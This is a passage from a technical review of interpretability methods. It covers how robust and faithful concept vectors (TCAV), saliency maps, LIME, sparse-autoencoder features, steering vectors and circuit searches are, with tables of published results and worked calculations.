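The comparison includes several estimators, one of which learns to mark the object's outline instead of classifying whole pictures. The table gives results for 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. The "pooled" versions first sum each channel over all positions.

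| Estimator | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Outline | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 | 0.913 |
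| Outline, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

New backgrounds removed most of the accuracy that logistic regression and the difference of means had achieved above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The outline estimator lost much less, but its accuracy was lower to begin with, and it needs pictures in which someone has already marked the object.

Hard accuracy may understate how useful a CAV is for TCAV, which uses only the CAV's direction. A new background can push all the pictures to one side of the classifier's boundary, which ruins the accuracy even if pictures with the object still lie further along the CAV than pictures without it. The segmentation score is hard to judge without knowing how large the objects are, since 0.16 is good if they fill 5% of the picture and poor if they fill 30% (own reasoning).

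Augmentation robustness resembles Martin's resistance criterion, except that the change affects test pictures instead of the concept set. For one picture, let $\Delta z$ be the change in its activations. The measure is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert},$$

where $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $N$ is the number of pictures. It equals 1 if every change is at right angles to the CAV. In a layer with 100,000 activations, a direction chosen at random is at nearly a right angle to almost everything, and its expected robustness is about 0.997. That is higher than 39 of the 40 values that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report for their estimators (own calculation). High robustness is therefore no evidence that a CAV means anything, although a low value can reveal that it responds to the background.

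TCAV was still of some use with misaligned CAVs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for "dog" and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using dog pictures as the inputs. With all the estimators, dog breeds scored around 0.7 and most other classes stayed close to 0.5. Several late layers showed no peak for dogs, even though classifiers usually become more accurate towards the end of a network. The researchers attribute the missing peak to poor alignment and advise against choosing a layer by accuracy alone.

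#### The cost of too much resistance

The difference of means was the best estimator in Martin's tests. Among the five estimators that kept positions separate, though, it did worst on hard accuracy, the segmentation score and every kind of augmentation robustness. It trailed logistic regression by only 0.016 on hard accuracy. But when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the number of training pictures from 10 to 250, logistic regression became more accurate, while the difference of means did not improve.

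They suggest that averaging is responsible. If 99 of 100 car pictures show a road and one does not, the exception contributes only a hundredth of the average. A classifier, however, can adjust its boundary to fit the exception and rely less on the road. Averaging limits how much any single picture can change the difference of means, whether that picture is wrong or is correct and informative.

Adding one zebra photograph roughly tripled the number of zebras that Martin's retrained SVM recognised as striped. Whether that was an improvement depends on what the analyst meant by "striped", which neither of Martin's criteria takes into account. A single mislabelled picture could have changed the SVM just as much for the worse.

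#### Why a classifier and an average can disagree

Logistic regression and the difference of means can each give a stable CAV, but the two CAVs can point in different directions. This is because logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the examples, while the difference of means gives the direction in which the activations differ on average.

In a hypothetical layer with two activations, stripes raise the first by 1. Brightness varies independently of stripes and raises both activations equally. If striped and random pictures are equally bright on average, the difference between their mean activations is (1, 0). The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the brightness, so its CAV points along (1, −1). This classifier separates striped from random pictures perfectly, and further samples would produce the same CAV direction.

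Suppose the gradient of the zebra logit is (1, 2). The sensitivity is then 1 for the difference of means and −0.7 for the classifier. Adding stripes to a picture changes only the first activation and raises the logit, so the sensitivity should be positive, as it is for the difference of means (own calculations). *Navigating Neural Space* found the difference of means closer to a concept's true direction than an SVM's CAV, which supports this account.

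The advantage disappears if brightness is linked to the concept. If the striped pictures are brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), while the best classifier still points along (1, −1). The two lines of research therefore don't contradict each other. The difference of means works well when disturbances affect both sets of pictures equally, but badly when other features accompany the concept. In that case, the analyst needs contrast pictures that match the concept pictures in everything but the concept, such as roads without cars when the concept is "car".

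### Comparing explanations with the network

Even a CAV that represents the right concept can explain the prediction incorrectly. Measuring faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, requires comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour.

Pfau and colleagues built two datasets that make this comparison possible. In the first, made from small pictures of clothing, they gave all T-shirts a spiral texture and all other shirts a zigzag texture, so that a network could use texture to tell them apart. They then blended a little zigzag into a T-shirt and ran the network again to see how much the texture affected its prediction. For the second dataset, they raised the contrast in microscope images of cancerous tissue but not in images of healthy tissue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded the change in the prediction.

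They compared these measured effects with TCAV's sensitivities and with those of their own method, RCAV. Instead of using the slope at an input's activations, RCAV takes a step of fixed length along the CAV and records how much the class probability changes:

$$s(x) = h_k\big(f(x) + \alpha v\big) - h_k\big(f(x)\big),$$

where $f$ and $h_k$ are the parts of the network before and after the chosen layer, $h_k$ ends in the probability of class $k$, $v$ is the CAV and $\alpha$ the length of the step, here 10. The table shows how often each method put two images in the right order, from less to more sensitive. Guessing would give 50%.

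| Method | Clothing textures | Tissue contrast |
|---|---|---|
| RCAV | 64% | 92% |
| TCAV | 53% | 45% |

For tissue contrast, TCAV's sensitivities had no detectable relation to the measured effects. RCAV also works with a CAV from logistic regression, so the direction can contain enough information about contrast. Pfau and colleagues conclude that the problem is TCAV's slope, which can't predict the effect of even a small change because the later layers are too non-linear. A more consistent or resistant CAV would not correct for this non-linearity.

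The comparison concerns individual images, and a TCAV score for a whole class could be right even if the sensitivities rank those images in the wrong order. If the model responds positively to contrast on every image, a TCAV score of 1 is correct however inaccurate the sizes of the sensitivities are. The result therefore undermines TCAV's sensitivities more than its scores, although the scores are calculated only from those sensitivities.

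#### A check with random explanations

Datasets with known answers are rare, so researchers often need a measure of faithfulness that works without them. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, examined such measures for methods that find their own concepts in a network's activations. These methods usually give each concept a direction and an importance for each class. Kumar and Ahuja ask how closely someone could reproduce the network's outputs from these alone. Their measure, SURF, predicts the logit of class $i$ as

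$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{ik}\, c_{ik},$$

where $c_{ik}$ says how strongly the input shows concept $k$, $\alpha_{ik}$ is that concept's importance and $K$ is the number of concepts. SURF then compares the predicted outputs with the real ones for all classes. One of its two errors is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

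Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two older measures on explanations whose relative quality they knew. They began with a perfect explanation, copied from the weights of the network's final layer. They then replaced its importances with random numbers, and after that its directions too. A good measure should give zero error for the perfect explanation and a larger error after each replacement.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
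|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Eval | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| C-SHAP-Eval | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE-Eval doesn't use the importances, so it didn't detect that they had become meaningless. C-SHAP-Eval, which trains its own small network to reconstruct the activations, rated the fully random explanation best. Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. Martin's criteria would fail a similar check, because an estimator that doesn't use its data meets both perfectly.

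Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to test seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies images into 101 kinds of object, with five concepts per class. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. Three others, CRAFT, C-SHAP and CDISCO, had errors between 0.878 and 0.932, about the same as the fully random explanation or worse. ICE matched the network's top class 98.9% of the time, but its probabilities were far off, with an error of 0.628.

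These figures don't transfer to TCAV, because SURF applies only to the final layer and TCAV does not claim to reproduce a network's outputs from a list of concepts. But TCAV has a related limitation, since even a score of 1 for "striped" doesn't show how much of the zebra logit depends on stripes, or whether an untested concept matters more.

### Why robustness is still necessary

None of this makes an unstable score more useful. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a score that changes between runs of the same analysis can reverse a conclusion without anyone noticing. The danger is greatest for borderline concepts, where the analyst most needs a reliable answer. People also use scores to rank concepts and to compare layers and classes, and they increasingly report scores in regulated settings. If an auditor's second run contradicts the first, the auditor can't defend either result.

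A formula from the theory of psychological testing shows how robustness and accuracy combine. Suppose an analyst scores many concepts once each. Let $V_b$ be the variance of the concepts' long-run average scores and $V_w$ the variance from run to run. If the run-to-run errors are independent of everything else, the correlation between a single score $T$ and the concept's true influence $X$ is

$$\mathrm{corr}(T, X) = \mathrm{corr}(\bar T, X)\,\sqrt{\frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}},$$

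where $\bar T$ is the long-run average score. The square root depends on consistency and can't exceed 1. The other factor says how well the average score measures what it should, and consistency has no bearing on it.

If the long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.284, as Martin found for the default SVM at mixed9, scores from a single run correlate at 0.58 with those averages. With the 0.042 for the difference of means and 500 random images, the correlation is 0.98. An estimator whose average score correlates at 0.9 with the true influence would therefore reach a correlation of only 0.52 in a single run at the higher noise level. At the lower noise level, an estimator whose average correlates at 0.3 would reach only 0.29. Averaging ten independent runs would raise the noisy estimator to 0.82, while the consistent one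 would stay at about 0.3 however many runs were averaged (own calculations).

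## The same limits in other explanation methods

The problem that an estimator can meet Martin's criteria by ignoring its data is not specific to concepts. Write $E(f, x, s)$ for the explanation that a method gives for model $f$ and input $x$ with random seed $s$. A stability test changes the seed, the input or the method's data a little and measures how far the explanation moves, for example

$$\lVert E(f, x, s) - E(f, x', s') \rVert .$$

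If the method always returns the same explanation $c$, this distance is 0 whatever the analyst changes. The method therefore passes every stability test, although $c$ contains no information about $f$. To detect this failure, the analyst needs to change something that should alter a good explanation, most obviously the model.

### Maps that ignore the network

Saliency maps are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly influenced a prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers, block by block from the output back to the input, until nothing the network had learned remained. They recomputed the maps after each of the 17 steps.

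The plain gradient maps changed, as did the maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change. This method follows the gradient back through the network but discards negative values at every rectified linear unit. The maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM maps by Guided Backpropagation maps, also stayed the same.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to over 95% accuracy on them, which required memorising the labels. The Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten digit still marked most of the digit as relevant.

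These maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that involves no trained model. Its output depends on the picture but not on the network being explained, so it is a realistic version of the constant explanation. It can also look convincing, because the edges of a bird tend to lie in the regions a viewer expects a bird classifier to use.

Maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the input still looked like the original picture after randomisation, but their correlation with the original maps fell to about zero when the signs of the values were kept. A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose 80% of the pixels are 0, the rest are 1, and the gradients before and after randomisation are unrelated normal random numbers. The two maps then have a correlation of 0 with signs and, solely because they share the same input, 0.58 without them (own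 calculation).

A method that fails this test isn't always faulty. If each picture contains one object on a plain background, a reasonable map may highlight that object for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this modified check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees with the original results in one respect. On images, every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights.

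Passing is even weaker evidence. A method could compute a checksum of the network's weights and display it as a pattern of pixels. This would explain nothing, but the method would pass the randomisation test because the pattern changes completely when the weights change. It would also pass every stability test because the pattern is constant for a fixed network (own reasoning).

### When a good explanation should change

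Stability tests can also reject a correct explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. They measured this with a local Lipschitz constant,

$$\hat L(x_i) = \max_{\lVert x_j - x_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert E(x_i) - E(x_j) \rVert_2}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2},$$

where $E(x)$ is the explanation for input $x$. The fraction divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and the maximum selects the worst input within a distance $\epsilon$, which was 0.1 in their experiments. For data made up of categories, where a tiny change has no meaning, they compared only examples that were already in the test set.

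They applied the test to seven methods, including LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of one input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the input's features. Most methods did poorly, and those that treat the model as a black box did worse than those that use gradients. In one case, an almost invisible change to a photograph lowered the probability of "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different saliency map.

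The search for the worst input tried at most 200 candidates, and only 40 for LIME and SHAP, so it can underestimate the maximum, particularly for those two. The constant also depends on scale. Dividing every explanation by 1,000 makes a method look 1,000 times more robust without changing the content of the explanations (own reasoning).

The deeper problem is that the model's own behavior may change abruptly. For example, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ outputs the larger of its two inputs. At (0.501, 0.5) only the first input matters, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.5, 0.501) it is (0, 1). The output is 0.501 at both points, but the ratio in the Lipschitz test is 1,000 (own calculation). Both gradients are correct, so the right explanation can change even when the prediction doesn't. A method that gave both points the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of them.

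Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this objection themselves. They describe a classifier that uses both the object and irregular background noise, and ask whether the explanation should include the noise. They think it probably should if the user is debugging the classifier. But they think the explanation may even have to be more robust than the model if the user wants to understand the objects as well as the classifier.

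### Noise that more samples remove

An explanation may also be unstable because the method stops sampling before its result settles. For a photograph, LIME divides the picture into patches, hides random selections of them, and fits a linear model to the network's responses. A second run hides different selections and gives the patches somewhat different weights, although neither the picture nor the network has changed.

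In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved that LIME's explanations concentrate around a fixed limit when many copies are generated, and they gave a formula for that limit. More computing time can therefore reduce this kind of instability. A variant called S-LIME estimates how many copies a stable explanation requires, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025).

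The Lipschitz test mixes this noise with changes in the model. Suppose the total variance of one explanation is $\tau^2/n$ for $n$ copies, and $E_\infty$ is the limit. For two independent runs on nearby inputs, the average squared difference is then

$$\lVert E_\infty(x) - E_\infty(x') \rVert^2 + \frac{2\tau^2}{n}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, $n = 1{,}000$ and inputs 0.01 apart, the second term produces a typical ratio of 4.5 even if the two limits are identical. Reducing that ratio to 0.1 takes two million copies (own calculations). An analyst can estimate the second term by running the method twice on the same input, and only what exceeds this estimate can be due to the model.

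The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports three sources of uncertainty that Tan and colleagues found in LIME: the random sampling, the choice of how close the copies should be to the original, and differences in the explained model from one data point to another. Generating more copies removes only the sampling error. The choice of distance changes the quantity that LIME estimates, much as the choice of random examples does for a CAV.

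### The price of smoothing

An analyst can make gradients steadier by averaging them over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the explanations of SmoothGrad and of C-LIME, a variant of LIME, have a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma},$$

where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the steepest slope of the model and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. More noise makes the explanation more robust, and a steeper model makes it less so.

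A rectified linear unit, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, illustrates the drawback of this smoothing. Its true slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, whereas the smoothed slope is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is, as before, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table gives the results for two inputs (own calculations).

| Noise $\sigma$ | Slope at $x = 0.1$ | Slope at $x = -0.1$ | Actual Lipschitz constant | Proven limit |
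|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | infinite | – |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

As the noise grows, the explanation approaches 0.5 for every input, and its Lipschitz constant keeps improving. Extreme smoothing thus turns an accurate method into the constant explanation.

But smoothing can also improve predictions. The function $f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$ is a straight line with a fine ripple. Its slope ranges from −9 to 11, but increasing $x$ by 0.1 always raises the output by between 0.08 and 0.12. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the smoothed slope is almost exactly 1, which predicts the effect of that step much better than the exact slope (own calculations). Similarly, Pfau and colleagues found that a step of fixed length along a CAV predicted measured effects better than TCAV's slope.

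Whether robustness and faithfulness conflict therefore depends on the question being asked. The exact slope describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, and the smoothed slope describes what happens on average in a neighbourhood of size $\sigma$. An analyst who chooses $\sigma$ only to make the explanation stable is choosing which question to answer based on stability alone.

### Using a model's symmetries

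Some models have mathematical properties that determine how their explanations should behave. For example, if a model gives the same output for an input and a shifted copy, a map of important features should shift with the input. An explanation without positions, such as a ranking of influential training examples, should stay the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023), Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced measures of both requirements, using "equivariance" for an explanation that transforms with the input and "invariance" for one that stays the same.

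This test avoids the difficulty with the Lipschitz constant. The model treats both inputs alike by construction, so any unexpected difference between the explanations must come from the method.

Many methods failed, partly because of the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of any feature. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input. The output of the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ doesn't change when its inputs swap places. With the baseline (1, 0), the input (2, 3) receives the importances (1.5, 4.5). Swapping the inputs should give (4.5, 1.5), but the method returns (2, 4). With the baseline (0, 0), both orders give (3, 3), as they should (own calculations). Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend baselines that the symmetry leaves unchanged. For methods that compare examples by their activations, they recommend layers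 whose activations the symmetry leaves unchanged.

A map with the same value at every pixel also passes the test, so this test, like other stability tests, can accept an uninformative explanation (own reasoning). It also requires the model to have an exact symmetry, and an ordinary photo classifier has few of these.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Researchers also study language models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which find concepts without being given examples. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation list $h$ as a sum of a few of them:

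$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j(h)\, d_j .$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is its strength (zero for most features), and $b$ is a constant. In a TopK autoencoder, only $k$ features can be active at a time. Training starts from random weights, so one can repeat it with another seed and check whether the same features appear again.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders trained on identical data in an identical order. Because the features have no fixed order, they paired each feature of one run with a feature of the other so that the total cosine similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by the direction that detects it and matching by the direction that represents it gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The runs shared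 42% of features for the small model Pythia-160M and 30% for a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that such pessimism is premature. They measured consistency as the average cosine similarity of all matched pairs and reached 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, after choosing the training settings that gave the highest consistency. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared three runs on Pythia-70M for three values of $k$.

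| Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Shared between two runs | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Shared between two runs | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Average cosine similarity of pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Average chance of reappearing in another run | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, $k = 64$ | Found in both other runs | 64% |
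| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, $k = 128$ | Found in both other runs | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, $k = 256$ | Found in both other runs | 3% |

The figure of 0.80 is an average similarity, so it doesn't show what share of features match. For example, 70% perfect matches and 30% with a similarity of 0.33 would also average 0.80 (own calculation). The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different layers, dictionary sizes and matching rules. But all of them are far above chance. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, none of its features reached a similarity of 0.7 with the other dictionary.

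Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap as the number of active features, $k$, rose, and more overlap with longer training. At $k = 256$, most of the features that Lim and colleagues trained were almost never active, and only about 16% of the others were stable.

The evidence is mixed on how an autoencoder's architecture affects its consistency. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the random seed than an older type that penalizes feature strength, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK and a close relative were the most consistent of seven types. They tuned every type for consistency, which may explain the different result, though nobody seems to have tested this.

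An analyst with one run can still estimate which features would reappear in another run. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run. Their classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a classifier that used only how often each feature was active. The best single predictor was crowding, the similarity of a feature to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

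Sparse autoencoders can perform about equally well while learning different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). With only 5 million tokens, the reconstructed activations preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. Yet for one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the reference, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. The 29% is best compared with the overlap between two runs on the full 500 million tokens, which may also be well below 100% (own reasoning).

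#### Random language models

A convincing description also doesn't prove that a feature is real. Paulo and Belrose found features with highly accurate descriptions that were missing from another run, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the weight-randomisation check to language models. In many settings, autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights scored about as well as those from the trained model, both on how well automatic descriptions fitted the features and on how well the features reconstructed the activations.

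Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, features from a trained Pythia-1B did much better than those from a random version on most tests with known concepts, but only slightly better on automatic descriptions. The random model scored higher on one test, which checks whether removing the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected. A researcher should therefore run the random baseline separately for each measure.

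### Stable steering vectors with unreliable effects

Steering vectors, which are usually differences of means, are the method most similar to CAVs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour and attitudes.

Vectors for the same behaviour varied widely when they were computed from 5 to 30 examples. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from repeated draws had cosine similarities above 0.99, so they would easily meet any consistency criterion. But adding the vector made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

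Averaging explains how both can be true. If the activation differences for single pairs of answers have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $c$ with one another, two independent averages of $n$ differences have a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{nc}{1 + (n-1)c}.$$

For $n = 500$ and $c = 0.17$ this is 0.99, although a single difference has an average cosine similarity of only about 0.41 with the vector (own calculation). The average is therefore stable even though the individual differences point in many directions. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better for behaviours whose differences agreed more closely, so an analyst needs to know how much the differences vary, which the average does not show.

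They also computed vectors from the same questions using seven prompt styles. The similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no style produced clearly better steering than the others.

Researchers disagree about how to make steering vectors more reliable. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering tends to be unreliable for the same behaviours in different models, and it suggests better datasets or better ways to extract the vectors as possible solutions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) varied the training prompts and concluded that better training data won't solve the problem. It suggests that a single direction is too simple to describe how the model represents some behaviours, in which case more examples would give a more precise estimate of the direction, but the direction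 would still describe the behaviour poorly.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. To find one, researchers measure how much each connection matters. They run the model on an input $x$, give connection $e$ the value it would have for an altered input $x'$, and record the change in the output:

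$$S(e) = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big),$$

where $M_e$ is the value the connection carries and $Y$ measures the output. They average the scores over many inputs and keep the connections with the highest averages.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated the circuit found by a search as an estimate with a sampling error. They studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled the inputs 100 times, repeated the search each time, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also reworded prompts and changed the search settings. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

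Even when the scores for one task in GPT-2 small were computed exactly, a connection's importance still varied greatly from one input to the next. An exact score has no estimation error for a given pair of inputs, so this part of the instability comes from the model and the choice of altered inputs. Faster approximate methods then add their own errors.

The final selection can amplify small differences, just as the sign does in TCAV. Suppose 100 connections always pass the threshold and another 100 lie so close to it that each passes half the time. Two independent searches then share about 125 of the 175 connections they find between them, a Jaccard index of 0.71, even though the average scores may barely differ (own calculation).

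*Certified Circuits* (2026) shows that researchers can make the selection stable. Its procedure repeats the search on randomly reduced sets of examples and guarantees that a limited number of changes to the dataset won't alter the result. Across 40 seeds and 100 ImageNet classes, circuits in vision models had an average overlap of 0.973. But each run already combined searches on 1,000 reduced sets. A share estimated from 1,000 trials has a standard error of at most 0.016, so runs that differ only in their reduced sets should agree closely (own calculation). The overlap shows that little noise remains in the procedure, but it doesn't show whether another procedure would find the same circuit.

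### A faulty method or several valid descriptions

If two runs still disagree after sampling noise is removed, the method may have failed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between autoencoders to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. They regard the features as a useful way to divide the activations, but doubt that any run gives a complete list of what the model uses.

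Another possibility is that the runs represent the same information with different features. Suppose one run represents a four-dimensional space by its four axes, and another by (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. Every feature of the second run has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis, so no features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Yet if features can have negative strengths, both sets can represent every point in the space exactly (own calculation).

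Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Most features returned in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and these dimensions were similar across runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one run did almost as well in another. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their being used less often. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

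This evidence supports the second reading for whole groups of features, but not for individual ones. If a feature is an arbitrary axis within a shared space, its description reflects that run's choice of axes. An analyst could report the space instead, but would lose the short verbal label that made the feature attractive.

Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with room for 160. The learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but the features from two runs matched each other with an average of only 0.77. Song and colleagues conclude that each run found a different and equally valid set. However, the first average uses only the best match for each of the 80 true features, while the second includes all 160 learned features. The surplus features could therefore account for much of the gap, whether or not they are valid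 (own reasoning).

Ghosh and colleagues list conditions under which more data would make two dictionaries converge. Both training runs must use the same objective, the data must represent it well, and training must come close to the optimum. The best solutions must also share the same features. If this last condition fails, the dictionaries can still differ even with unlimited data and perfect training. Méloux and colleagues see the same problem with circuits, since several incompatible circuits can satisfy the usual criteria equally well.

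Interventions can help to tell the readings apart. Suppose a model computes the same quantity in two places, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $\max(a, b)$ (own example). One search returns the circuit $a$ and another returns $b$. Each circuit reproduces the output perfectly on its own, so both are valid by that criterion. From either circuit alone, one might conclude that removing its component would break the model, but the other component still supplies the same value. The output changes only if both are removed. The disagreement between the searches pointed to the backup component, which a method that always returned $a$ would have hidden.
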